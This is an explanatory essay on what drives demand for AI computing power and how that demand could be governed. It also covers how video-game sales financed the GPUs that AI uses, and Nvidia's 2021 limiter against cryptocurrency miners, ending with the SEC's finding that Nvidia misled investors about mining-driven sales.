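# What drives demand for AI computing power, and how that demand could be governed

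## What AI computing is and what governing its demand means

AI compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI systems. It comes from thousands of specialised chips housed in data centres, which can draw as much electricity as a city. Compute is one of the three technical inputs to AI, along with data and algorithms, and the only physical one. Gamers and cryptocurrency miners paid for much of the early hardware, and demand later came from AI research, AI services, advertising systems and governments. Governing this demand means influencing who gets compute, how much they get, and what they use it for. Governments already do this when they ban the sale of certain chips abroad, require developers to report large projects, or buy computers for universities.

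### Units and chips

The basic unit of AI computing is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step such as one multiplication. The size of a job, such as training a model, is measured in FLOP, and the speed of a machine in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) puts the theoretical peak of Colossus, the largest AI supercomputer in March 2025, at 2 × 10^20 FLOP/s. At that speed, a job of 10^26 FLOP would take 500,000 seconds, or a little under six days. A real run takes longer because chips spend part of their time waiting for data.

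A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is a chip that does many simple calculations in parallel. Engineers designed GPUs to draw images on a screen, but around 2010 to 2012 researchers began to train neural networks on them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) traces the present era of AI to that step. An AI chip is a GPU or other processor designed for AI work in data centres. To identify AI chips, Pilz and colleagues look for three technical features: support for the short number formats common in AI training, circuits dedicated to multiplying matrices (tables of numbers), and memory that delivers data very quickly. They also consider whether anyone has trained a notable model on the chip.

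The line between AI chips and gaming chips is partly a matter of convention. The research organisation Epoch AI leaves the gaming GPUs of Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, out of its chip counts, though it notes in its *Methodology* that some AI practitioners use them. Sastry and colleagues point out that consumer chips are becoming powerful enough for uses that export controls on data-centre chips were meant to prevent.

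Because AI chips differ widely in speed, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, named after the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides a chip's peak number of operations per second on 8-bit numbers by that of the H100, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. US export rules use a related measure, total processing performance, which also accounts for bit length. These measures are based on chip specifications, but actual performance also depends on memory and the connections between chips, and the difference can be large. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, while its raw computing capacity had grown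 2.6 times.

### Research, training and inference

Developers use compute for two broad purposes, research and inference. Research compute is all the compute used to make models. It covers experiments, generating synthetic data (text or other material that models produce for training), training models that are never released, and the final training run for the model that is released. Inference is running a finished model to produce answers or actions.

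A single training run takes vastly more compute than a single answer, but a popular service gives billions of answers. Sastry and colleagues judged in 2024 that inference already took up most AI compute, and cited an estimate by Amazon's cloud business that inference made up 90% of the workload there. The balance is different at a company at the frontier of research, such as OpenAI, which split its 2025 compute about equally between research and inference, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). A legal rule that counts only the operations of a final training run leaves out the compute used for earlier experiments and for all later use of the model.

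### Why developers want more

The technical reason is a pattern that researchers call scaling laws. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, in which Heim, Anderljung and two co-authors summarize their 2024 paper, describes how a model's performance on its training objective improves predictably as training compute increases. For a language model, that objective is typically to predict the next word, so a developer can estimate in advance how much better a larger model will predict text. Scaling laws do not give the market value of that improvement, so they cannot by themselves explain why anyone pays for it.

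Competition is part of the explanation. Epoch AI's median estimates are that OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and Google DeepMind about 1.6 million, but the estimates are so uncertain that either could have been ahead. Epoch AI also found that the record for the largest single data centre changed hands six times between June 2025 and May 2026, among sites belonging to Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. This looks like a race, but the pattern would be much the same if each company were simply building to meet growing demand from its own customers.

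The evidence for revenue from use is more direct. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic sought more compute in 2026 in response to fast-growing demand for its models. In May of that year, an analysis listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* found that demand for tokens, the fragments of words that language models read and write, appeared to be growing much faster than supply. More customers mean more inference, and their payments help finance the next round of research.

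Economists call demand for AI chips derived demand because it depends on what the chips can do and what that work can earn. A law firm pays for an AI assistant, and the assistant's developer rents chip-hours from a cloud company. The cloud company orders chips from a designer such as Nvidia, which orders them from a factory. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, so the company that wants the computing is often not the one that buys the chips, and a rule aimed at one may not affect the other.

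Derived demand can also shift while the price of a chip stays the same. A new product that people will pay for raises it, and a restriction that makes the chip useless for a certain task lowers it among buyers who wanted the chip for that task. A method that needs fewer operations per answer could raise or lower it, depending on the price elasticity of demand, which is how much more AI people use when its price falls. Because research compute is needed before there is a product to sell, part of the demand depends on what investors expect AI to earn. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) attributes the fast growth in OpenAI and Anthropic's share of the world's compute to both revenue and funding.

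### How fast the quantities have grown

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026, updated November) reports that training compute for frontier language models, the most capable of their time, has grown fivefold each year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. The performance of the leading AI supercomputers has grown more slowly. Pilz and colleagues found that it rose by a factor of 2.5 a year between 2019 and early 2025, doubling every nine months. The number of chips and the performance per chip each grew by a factor of 1.6 a year. Hardware costs and power needs both roughly doubled every year. By March 2025, Colossus, a supercomputer owned by the AI company xAI (now SpaceXAI), had 200,000 chips, an estimated hardware cost of $7 billion and a power demand of about 300 megawatts, as much as 250,000 households.

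Longer training runs account for some of the gap between the two rates. Epoch AI estimates that the time frontier language models spend in training has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. Multiplying this by 2.5 gives 3.5, which is still short of five, but the two series cover different machines and periods, so they need not match exactly. Runs longer than about nine months stop making economic sense, because a developer does better to start later. On current trends, frontier models will reach that length around 2027 (range 2025 to 2029). To keep the same pace of growth, developers would then need even more chips at once.

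Epoch AI calculates that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, faster than the earlier supercomputer trend. In November 2026 the largest site was Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, with the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from roughly six times in 2023, when the first wave of demand after ChatGPT coincided with Nvidia's new H100. The leading developers can keep increasing their compute faster than total supply grows only by taking a larger share from other users, and that share cannot exceed 100 percent.

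### Monitoring, limiting and directing

Sastry and colleagues argue that compute can give policymakers three capacities, which they call visibility, allocation and enforcement. Roughly, this means a government can monitor, direct or limit compute. Limiting compute counts as enforcement when it backs up a prohibition, but as allocation when a state merely wants a rival to have less.

A government might monitor compute by requiring cloud companies to report very large training jobs and check the identity of the customers behind them, or by joining an international register of AI chips. Some of this monitoring needs little intrusion. Heim and colleagues observe that an operator can often tell a training cluster from one serving customers without looking at anyone's files, because a cluster serving customers has constant internet traffic, while a training cluster usually reads data stored locally.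 A government can direct compute by paying for access for universities, small companies or projects in public health and clean energy. It could also hold a large reserve of compute and release or withhold it to change the pace of AI progress.

Limits range from export bans to proposed devices that do not yet exist. One such device is a chip that would make fast connections with only a small number of others, so a buyer could use it for modest work but could not assemble thousands for a frontier training run.

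The argument for governing AI through compute is that compute is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and that very few suppliers produce it. Unlike data, algorithms and trained models, which are easy to copy and hard to take back, a chip can be in only one place at a time. Evidence since 2024 broadly supports this argument but qualifies its details.

The largest sites are the easiest to detect because they need buildings, cooling and power on an industrial scale. Even so, the survey described in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute in September 2026, across 86 sites. That is a large share for an organisation without legal powers, but it leaves out more than half. The quantity of compute is easy to measure for whoever holds the records and much harder for an outsider. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Amazon had 2.5 million of its own Trainium2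 chips; the company then disclosed about 1.4 million. A regulator that wants accurate totals therefore needs to require companies to report them.

Attempts to exclude buyers from AI chips do not always succeed. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers this gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Trade statistics cannot prove smuggling, but these suggest that a physical good is excludable only to the extent that customs officers and sellers keep it from excluded buyers.

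The concentration of supply is the best established of the four. One company in Taiwan manufactures almost all AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), and a few firms design most of them. Since 2022, about 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. A rule that binds a few companies in a few countries can therefore reach most of the world's supply.

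### Buyers and producers

Reporting duties, identity checks, licences for large training runs and free computing time for academics all act on the people who buy or use compute. Other measures act on production. The United States and the European Union have each put about $50 billion of subsidies into chip manufacturing, and the United States restricts exports of the machines and software used to make advanced chips.

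The two kinds overlap, often in the same document. The US export rules of October 2022 limited buyers by barring the sale of leading AI chips to Chinese organisations, and limited producers by controlling the equipment for making them. A restriction built into a chip is formally a production measure, since the designer must carry it out, but its purpose is to change what the user can do. Limits on buyers can also affect production. Buyers who lose access to foreign chips have a stronger reason to pay for domestic ones, and critics of the export controls have argued that they speed up China's efforts to build its own supply chain. Others reply that China was pursuing independence long before 2022. The question for demand policy is whether a limit removes demand or sends it to another supplier.

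### What can go wrong

Sastry and colleagues include warnings with their case. They offer their list of policies as illustrations and disagree with one another about the merits. Several of them worked at OpenAI, which has an obvious interest in how governments treat large developers. Heim and colleagues say it is healthy to be suspicious for that reason.

Privacy is one concern. Data centres handle personal and commercial secrets, and each additional party with access to information about their use is another possible source of leaks. A government file on who is training what, and where, would attract spies. One proposed remedy is to apply the rules only to industrial quantities of compute. For example, identity checks limited to direct purchasers of large amounts of cloud capacity would barely affect ordinary users.

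Concentrated power is harder to guard against, because the feature that makes compute governable also makes control over it valuable. Officials who can grant or refuse compute can favour their friends, and large companies have an incentive to shape the rules so that smaller ones cannot meet them. Proposed safeguards include judicial review, public reports, protection for whistleblowers, and limits on what a regulator may ask for. These familiar checks on agencies work only if the state respects them. In an authoritarian state, the power to control compute could entrench the regime.

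Compute rules also miss dangerous systems that need little compute. AlphaFold 2, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins, outperformed humans at its task after fewer than 10^23 operations of training, about a hundredth of what models like GPT-4 required. A threshold low enough to catch a harmful model of that size would also catch many harmless ones. The paper's advice to leave small-scale computing alone protects privacy but leaves this gap open.

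Each year, better algorithms reduce the compute needed for any given ability, and cheaper chips reduce the price of that compute. Heim and colleagues argue that the most capable models will probably still come from the few developers with the most compute, as long as scaling keeps improving models. That is a good reason to watch those developers, but watching them helps less when the danger comes from a fixed level of ability, which a growing number of people will be able to afford.

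## How video games paid for the chips that AI uses

Nvidia built its business on graphics chips for home computer games. AI researchers later bought the same chips because they were fast, cheap and already in the shops. Until the mid-2010s, gamers paid for most of the engineering. Data centres now bring in about 93% of Nvidia's revenue. Whether a fall in demand for games could still slow AI depends on how this shift happened and what the two markets still share.

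### The same arithmetic

A game stores each object as a set of points. To turn or move the object, a GPU multiplies the coordinates of every point by a matrix. In a flat picture, a matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d) moves the point (x, y) to a new position:

- new x = a·x + b·y
- new y = c·x + d·y

For a quarter turn anticlockwise, the rows of the matrix are (0, −1) and (1, 0), so the point (3, 2) moves to (−2, 3). Calculating the new position takes four multiplications and two additions. Games in three dimensions use four-by-four matrices, and a scene can contain millions of points. The GPU must also work out a colour for each of the roughly two million pixels on a high-definition screen, often 60 times a second.

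A layer of a neural network computes each output by multiplying its inputs by a row of weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and adding the results. Doing this for every row is a matrix multiplication. If the inputs are 3 and 2 and the rows of weights are (0.5, −1) and (2, 0.25), the outputs are 0.5 × 3 − 1 × 2 = −0.5 and 2 × 3 + 0.25 × 2 = 6.5. Many networks then replace negative numbers with zero, so the next layer receives 0 and 6.5. During training, the computer compares the final output with the correct answer and works back through the layers to find how each weight should change, which also consists mostly of matrix multiplication. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 16.8 million weights, and each training example requires a multiplication for every weight.

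Graphics and neural networks both require many calculations, most of which do not depend on one another, so a chip can do them at the same time. An ordinary computer's main processor, the CPU, has a few powerful cores that work quickly through varied instructions. A GPU has hundreds or thousands of simple arithmetic units that apply one instruction to many numbers at once. It would run a word processor badly, but it is well suited to these two jobs.

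### From programmable graphics to AlexNet

The graphics chips of the 1990s could carry out only the drawing steps that engineers had wired into them. From 2001, game developers could write short programs, called shaders, to control how a chip lit and coloured a surface. Researchers realised that they could also use shaders for other calculations. They stored numbers as pixel colours, had the chip draw a picture, and read the answer from the result. This required graphics programming, which few scientists wanted to learn.

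Nvidia removed that obstacle in 2007 with CUDA, software that lets programmers write GPU code in a version of C, a general-purpose programming language. CUDA worked on gaming cards as well as professional ones, so a student could try it on a home computer. In an annual report from CUDA's early years, Nvidia told shareholders that its GPUs were more cost-effective and power-efficient than traditional clusters of CPUs. Nvidia was promoting its own product, but university groups soon found large speed gains when they trained neural networks on graphics cards.

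The result that convinced the field came in 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a network, later known as AlexNet, in an annual competition to recognise the contents of photographs. The correct label was missing from AlexNet's five best guesses for 15.3% of the test images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. The researchers trained it on 1.2 million images with two Nvidia GTX 580 gaming cards, splitting the network between them because each card's 3 gigabytes of memory was too little to train all of it. Training took five to six days. At their theoretical peak, the two cards could have carried out about 1.5 × 10^18 operations in that time. The Colossus supercomputer of March 2025 could match that in under a hundredth of a second.

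The Toronto team used unmodified gaming cards. After AlexNet, Nvidia began to adapt its chips for AI. In 2017 it added tensor cores, circuits dedicated to multiplying small matrices, to its V100 data-centre chip, and a year later to its gaming cards. Games use tensor cores to sharpen images drawn at a lower resolution. The market researcher Jon Peddie notes in *Are dedicated gaming GPUs doomed?* that these circuits raised the cost of the silicon. Every recent Nvidia gaming card can therefore also serve as a small AI processor, and gamers now pay for circuits that Nvidia first designed for AI.

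### Why gamers' money mattered

Designing an advanced chip costs about the same whether the company sells 10,000 of them or 10 million. A hypothetical $500 million design would add $50 to the cost of each card if spread over 10 million gaming cards, but $50,000 if spread over 10,000 cards for AI researchers. AlexNet was trained on two GTX 580 gaming cards, which went on sale in late 2010 for about $500 each, or about $1,000 for the pair.

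AI researchers could not have financed such a chip themselves, and a new line of chips for a few hundred university laboratories would have been a reckless investment for a company of Nvidia's size. In the fiscal year to January 2011, when the GTX 580 came out, Nvidia had revenue of $3.54 billion and a net profit of $253 million, after a loss of $68 million the year before.

Gamers gave Nvidia a mass market for its chips. In its annual review, Nvidia (2017) told shareholders that 200 million people played on GeForce, its line of gaming products. The company also described a single architecture that ran from home computers to servers. An improvement gamers had paid for could therefore go into a data-centre chip without a second full design effort.

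### How the two markets changed places

In the quarter to January 2016, Nvidia earned $810 million from gaming and $97 million from data centres, according to AnandTech's *NVIDIA Reports Q4 2017 And Fiscal 2017 Results*. In the quarter to January 2026, it earned $3.7 billion from gaming and $62.3 billion from data centres, according to its *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2026 Results*. Gaming revenue grew 4.6-fold over those ten years, while data-centre revenue grew more than 640-fold.

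The table gives Nvidia's revenue in billions of dollars. The first two rows come from Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2017 Results*, the next two from its 2026 commentary, and the July quarter from its table of revenue by market. The October figures come from Nvidia's results announcement and *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Tom's Hardware, 2026).

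| Period | Data centres | Gaming | All business outside data centres | Total | Data-centre share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year to January 2016 | 0.34 | 2.8 | 4.7 | 5.0 | 6.8% |
| Year to January 2017 | 0.83 | 4.1 | 6.1 | 6.9 | 12.0% |
| Year to January 2025 | 115.2 | 11.4 | 15.3 | 130.5 | 88.3% |
| Year to January 2026 | 193.7 | 16.0 | 22.2 | 215.9 | 89.7% |
| Quarter to July 2026 | 89.0 | not separate | 7.2 | 96.2 | 92.5% |
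| Quarter to October 2026 | 107.6 | not separate | 8.2 | 115.8 | 92.9% |

Most of the change happened after 2022. Fortune (2018) reported data-centre sales of $1.9 billion for the year to January 2018, more than double the year before but still small next to gaming. Epoch AI lists $15.0 billion for the year to January 2023 and $47.5 billion for the year after, when the first wave of demand for the H100 arrived. Gaming also grew, with annual revenue rising nearly sixfold over the decade.

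Nvidia stopped reporting gaming revenue separately in May 2026. It now includes gaming in Edge Computing, a category that Nvidia (2026) defines as devices including PCs, game consoles, workstations, robots and cars. Our World in Data's *NVIDIA's quarterly revenue by market segment* (2026) shows that, in the eight quarters reported in both formats, the new category equals the sum of the old gaming, professional graphics, automotive and equipment-maker categories. Edge Computing revenue in the quarter to July 2026 was $7.2 billion, or 7.5% of Nvidia's total, which is therefore an upper limit for gaming. In the quarter to January 2026, gaming made up 64% of the combined categories. At that share, gaming revenue in the July quarter would have been about $4.6 billion, a little under 5% of the total.

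The buyers are also very different. In the October quarter, big cloud and consumer internet companies, Nvidia's largest customer category, bought $60.1 billion of its equipment, about seven times what Nvidia sold for PCs, consoles, workstations, robots and cars combined.

### What the markets share, and the memory shortage of 2026

Gaming cards and AI chips still share design work. Both run CUDA and use many of the same circuits. They also compete for factory capacity. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all AI chips, made Nvidia's recent Blackwell generation of gaming and data-centre chips with closely related processes, so a silicon wafer, the disc that chips are cut from, can be used for either.

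Gaming cards use graphics memory, while AI chips use high-bandwidth memory, which is faster and more expensive. Yet the same three companies, Samsung, SK hynix and Micron, make nearly all of both, and a new memory factory takes years to build. When AI companies offer more money, the manufacturers have good reason to shift production towards them. That leaves less memory for gaming cards, consoles and home computers.

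In its commentary on the quarter to January 2026, Nvidia warned that supply constraints would hold back gaming in the next quarter and beyond. It did not say which part was scarce, but its later warnings were about memory. S&P Global (2026) reported in September that Nvidia's management expected rising memory costs to reduce profit margins. Tom's Hardware reported that by the end of October Nvidia had promised to buy $390 billion of components and manufacturing capacity, up from $279 billion three months earlier. Nvidia attributed the increase mainly to memory contracts lasting several years. Makers of games consoles have to buy memory from the same manufacturers.

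Nvidia also has a financial reason to put scarce parts into AI chips first. S&P Global put the gross margin on gaming, the share of revenue left after the cost of making the goods, at 58.46% in the July quarter. The margin for the whole company was 75.0%. These figures are consistent with Peddie's expectation that data centres will take priority over gaming if they bring in the money.

The effect on gamers is harder to measure. Nvidia's accounts no longer show gaming sales separately, so outsiders can't tell from them how many cards the shortage kept off the market. When Nvidia changed its reporting, the hardware site Wccftech linked slower gaming sales to higher prices. But revenue from Edge Computing, the segment that now includes gaming, rose throughout 2026, from $5.8 billion in the quarter ending in January to $8.2 billion in the quarter ending in October. Higher prices can raise revenue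 even when a company sells fewer cards, and workstations may account for much of the growth. In the January quarter, sales of professional graphics rose 74% while gaming fell 13%, a fall Nvidia attributed to shops running down their stocks after the holidays.

More price rises may follow. Nvidia has been absorbing higher component costs to honour prices it had already agreed, and it plans new prices for the fiscal year that begins early in 2027. It has not announced which products the new prices will affect.

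### Would less demand for games slow AI?

*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) lists reducing the available compute as one way to slow AI, for example through rules on production and trade or by buying up compute. Discouraging video games would do this indirectly, because fewer gamers would mean less money for chip design, and so slower and more expensive chips for AI. Grace also warns against dismissing an obstacle as worthless because it isn't total, since a partial obstacle can still have a real effect. The amount by which discouraging video games would slow AI has changed enormously.

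Before about 2015, the argument was strong. In the year to January 2016, Nvidia's adjusted operating expenses, which include chip design, were $1.72 billion. Data-centre revenue would have covered a fifth of that even if all of it had been profit. If gaming earned the company's average gross margin of 56.8%, it contributed about $1.6 billion, or 93% of those expenses. If gaming sales had collapsed, Nvidia would have had to cut engineering or raise prices steeply for its other customers.

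Even then, AI research had other ways to get computing power. Sales of phones and home computers paid for much of the progress in chip factories, and Nvidia earned $750 million from professional graphics that year. Rich companies could also train large networks without GPUs. In 2012 a team at Google trained a very large network on 16,000 CPU cores spread over a thousand machines. A year later, Adam Coates and colleagues at Stanford showed that three machines with GPUs could train a network of that size. With fewer gamers, fewer university groups would probably have been able to compete and AlexNet would probably have come later, but it is hard to believe that the idea would have stayed undiscovered for decades.

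By the same calculation, Nvidia no longer needs gaming to cover its operating expenses. In the quarter to July 2026, its gross profit was about $72 billion and its operating expenses were $8.4 billion. Edge Computing, the segment that includes gaming, workstations and cars, contributed about $4.2 billion of that gross profit if all of it earned the gaming margin. Without the segment, Nvidia's gross profit would still have covered its operating expenses about eight times over.

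Peddie writes that chip companies raised production during the Covid pandemic on over-optimistic forecasts, and that demand for gaming GPUs then crashed. Cryptocurrency miners, who had also bought gaming cards, stopped buying them at about the same time. Yet Nvidia's data-centre revenue more than tripled in the year to January 2024. AI chip sales can therefore boom straight after a collapse in gaming, though this does not prove that the gaming slump had no effect on them, because the launch of ChatGPT had raised demand for AI chips in the meantime.

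While parts are scarce, less gaming could even speed AI up slightly, because wafers or memory that gamers gave up could go to data centres. A reply to the forum post *What if we stopped making GPUs for a bit?* argues that heavy cryptocurrency mining might delay AI by using up hardware, or hasten it by giving companies a stronger incentive to build faster GPUs. Gaming has similarly had both effects, since gamers financed better chips but also took chips that others might have used. Now that AI sales pay for AI chip design, gaming mainly affects AI by competing for parts.

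That gain would be small as well. Nvidia's data-centre revenue grew by $18.6 billion between the July and October quarters, more than twice Edge Computing's total revenue in the October quarter. Gaming's share of wafers may be larger than its share of revenue, because gaming cards sell for less per unit of silicon. But a freed wafer can become an AI chip only if high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging are also available.

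Gaming could become important to Nvidia again if AI spending collapsed. A steady $4.2 billion a quarter from gamers and other small customers would cover half of Nvidia's present operating expenses and help the company keep its engineers until demand returned. Gaming cards also give students and hobbyists a cheap way to learn CUDA. Both effects help AI over the long run, but neither would let a government slow frontier development by discouraging games.

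### What a halt in GPU production would do

The same forum post raises the question of what would happen if GPU production fell by 95% for a few years. This would affect AI directly rather than through the finances of chip design. Epoch AI estimates that the world's computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. If that growth continued, a stock of 100 chips would become 260 after one year and about 680 after two. If factories made only 5% of the intended additions, it would become 108 after one year and about 130 after two. This rough calculation ignores chips that wear out. Epoch AI puts a typical chip's life at three to six years, so a long halt would eventually shrink the stock.

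If chip production halted, existing chips would keep running, and their owners would profit. In November 2026, with production still rising, *Even Nvidia's Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang's Rubin Chips* (Observer, 2026) reported that customers were renewing rentals of Nvidia's older Hopper chips, which include the H100, at up to twice the original rate. A halt would push rents much higher. The richest AI companies could outbid universities and small firms for the remaining chips, and could move chips from serving customers to research. Better algorithms would continue to get more from each chip. Frontier AI would slow, but by less than you would expect from the number of chips, and much of the burden would fall on other users.

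The post also considers a milder measure, in which GPUs stop getting faster but factories keep making them. Based on Pilz and colleagues' figures, this would cut the annual growth of leading AI supercomputers from 2.5 times to 1.6 times, unless developers bought more chips to compensate.

A voluntary halt would be very hard to arrange. One person replying to the post objected that it would ask Nvidia to stop functioning as a business, and that any company that refused to join would profit enormously. This objection has become stronger as alternatives to Nvidia have grown. Google sells its own AI chips, and these sales contributed to a 103% rise in Google Cloud's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to Observer. A halt that applied only to Nvidia, or only to chips that count as GPUs, would send buyers to Google and Amazon.

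A compulsory halt at TSMC would affect most of those alternatives. It would also stop production of gaming cards and of the chips in many consoles, workstations and cars. To spare those products, a government would have to legally distinguish gaming chips from AI chips, which the US government has already found difficult when writing export rules.

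## Cryptocurrency mining and Nvidia's limiter on gaming cards

In February 2021 Nvidia tried to separate gamers from cryptocurrency miners, who were buying the same cards. It slowed its new gaming cards when they mined Ethereum, then the most profitable cryptocurrency to mine on a GPU, but didn't change their speed in games. The limit failed, even though mining should have been easy to single out.

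### Why miners bought gaming cards

A cryptocurrency keeps its record of payments on many computers at once, so it needs a way to decide who may add the next batch. Until September 2022, Ethereum used proof of work, a race to solve a puzzle by trial and error. A miner's computer combined the batch with a guessed number and ran both through a fixed formula. If the result fell below a target, the miner won new coins called ether. Somebody won about every 13 seconds, but a miner with a single graphics card almost never did. Miners therefore joined pools, which shared the winnings according to each member's hash rate, the number of guesses per second.

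Bitcoin works in a similar way, but since about 2013 its miners have used chips that can only mine. Ethereum's formula made such chips less attractive. Each guess had to fetch data 64 times from a file of several gigabytes, so faster calculation helped little without faster memory. Gaming cards already had plenty of fast memory. Kiffer, Skorik and colleagues explain in *The PoW Landscape in the Aftermath of The Merge* (2023) that some cryptocurrencies chose such formulas on purpose, so that people with ordinary hardware could take part.

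Miners' demand for cards rose and fell with the price of ether. Ether rose from under $10 to nearly $800 during 2017, according to *In the Matter of NVIDIA Corporation* (2022), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Vice reported that miners bought every modern card they could find that spring, especially mid-range ones, and began selling when ether lost half its value in a month. The price recovered to about $1,000 by January 2018, when Fortune (2018) reported that cards had become expensive enough to reduce miners' profits.

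The second boom was larger. Ether traded below $200 in May 2020 and above $3,000 a year later, according to Tom's Hardware's *Sorry Gamers, Ethereum Is More Valuable Than Ever*. In *Crypto-mining's half a billion dollar impact on AIB sales*, Peddie estimated how many cards went to miners from the ratio of graphics cards to new home computers. Miners build their own machines, so when card sales rise and computer sales don't, miners have probably bought the extra cards. He concluded that miners and speculators took about 25% of the cards shipped in the first quarter of 2021, roughly 700,000 cards worth $500 million, but warned that general shortages had made his method less precise than in 2017. Kiffer and colleagues cite a lower estimate, that Ethereum miners bought at least 10% of all GPUs made between October 2020 and March 2022. That estimate covers a longer period and a wider range of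 chips, so both figures can be right.

### What a miner would pay

A gamer decides what a card is worth to him by how much he enjoys playing. A miner can calculate it. In *GPU Prices and Cryptocurrency Returns* (Wilson, 2022), the highest price a miner will pay is

- price = a × H × E × T

where H is the card's hash rate, a is the ether earned per day for each unit of hash rate, E is the price of ether in dollars, and T is the number of days the miner will wait to recover his money. The first three terms multiplied together are the card's daily earnings.

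Wilson gives figures for the RTX 3080, one of Nvidia's faster gaming cards. In early September 2021 the card earned about $11.75 a day from mining. At that rate it would repay its list price of $699 in about 60 days, but shops had almost none. Over the summer it had sold for an average of $1,661 on a resale site, which mining would repay in about 141 days. A miner prepared to wait that long could outbid any gamer who valued the card at less than $1,661. If the price of ether doubled and nothing else changed, the miner could offer about $3,300. Electricity would lengthen the payback time by only about a week, since a card drawing 230 watts uses 5.5 kilowatt-hours a day, which cost 55 cents at 10 cents each.

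A 141-day payback period could look quite safe. *Valuation of Crypto-Currency Mining Operations* (2018) assumes that a card becomes worthless for mining after 18 months, which would leave more than a year of profit. But the price of ether could fall, or too many other miners could join. The network paid out a roughly fixed amount of ether however many people mined, so each newcomer reduced everyone else's share.

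This is one reason why card prices followed ether less closely than the formula predicts. A 1% rise in ether should raise a card's price by 1%, but Wilson found a same-day rise of only 0.22% for the RTX 3080, and no significant link for the RTX 3070 and 3090, which cost more per unit of hash rate. The Economist's *Crypto-miners are probably to blame for the graphics-chip shortage* says second-hand card prices moved nearly in lockstep with Ethereum, which overstates the link in the daily figures.

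### The limiter and the mining-only cards

Nvidia announced its response on 18 February 2021, a week before its RTX 3060 went on sale. Wuebbling (2021) wrote in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* that the card's driver, the software a computer uses to control it, would detect "specific attributes" of Ethereum mining and cut the hash rate by about 50%. The driver worked with firmware stored on the card.

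In May Nvidia extended the limit to newly made RTX 3060 Ti, 3070 and 3080 cards, as Wuebbling announced in *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers*. Sellers had to label these cards "Lite Hash Rate". Cards people already owned kept their full speed. PCWorld reported that Nvidia also exempted the RTX 3090, the fastest of the series.

Alongside the limiter, Nvidia introduced the Cryptocurrency Mining Processor (CMP), a line of cards that could not display graphics. Miners would have their own product, and gamers would not have to compete with them for gaming cards. Professional miners were worth serving separately because they bought cards by the pallet, sometimes directly from distributors (Smith and Cutress, 2021, *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware*), so shops could not stop them by selling only one card per customer.

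Between June and September 2021, the four gaming cards in Wilson's study still resold for 154% to 257% of their list prices. Ether had by then fallen well below its May peak of $4,132, and at one point was worth less than half that, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ether's Declining Price Could Be Good News for Enthusiasts Seeking New GPUs*. The resale prices cannot show how much higher they would have been without the limiter, because Wilson does not separate limited cards from unlimited ones, and memory and other parts had also become more expensive.

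A 50% limit was also too mild to make mining unprofitable. At half speed, an RTX 3080 would have earned $5.88 a day, so a miner willing to wait 141 days to recover the purchase price would still have paid up to $830, more than the list price of $699. At those earnings, even a limiter that nobody could remove would have reduced what miners would pay, but they would still have had reason to buy the card at list price.

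In any case, miners defeated the limit within about a year.

Nvidia's separate line of mining cards attracted some of the demand. Xing (2025), in *Exploration of Cryptocurrency Mining-Specific GPUs in AI Applications*, gives Nvidia's quarterly sales of these cards in the year to January 2022 as $155 million, $266 million, $105 million and $24 million. The $550 million total is only a little more than Peddie's estimate of what miners and speculators spent on gaming cards in a single quarter. Miners had good reasons to prefer gaming cards. *Valuation of Crypto-Currency Mining Operations* points out that manufacturers gave no warranty on an earlier generation of mining cards but two years on gaming cards. Miners could also sell gaming cards to gamers when the boom ended, but mining cards had no display output and so were no use for playing games.

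Miners could also buy from AMD, Nvidia's main competitor in gaming cards. AMD imposed no limit and, according to Peddie, regarded miners as customers too.

### What Nvidia knew about its buyers

The SEC's order concerns the first boom. In the two quarters from May to October 2017, Nvidia's gaming revenue was 52% and then 25% higher than a year earlier. Its sales staff, particularly in China, reported that miners were behind much of the increase, and employees estimated that mining was a significant factor. Nvidia had launched an earlier line of mining-only cards that year. It told investors about sales of these cards, but did not tell them until its annual report in February 2018 that mining was also raising sales of gaming cards.

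Investors wanted to know how much Nvidia was selling to miners because that demand could disappear if the price of ether fell. The SEC found that Nvidia had misled investors further by disclosing sales of its mining-only cards, which gave the impression that miners were buying those cards and gamers were buying the rest. In May 2022 Nvidia agreed to pay a $5.5 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings.

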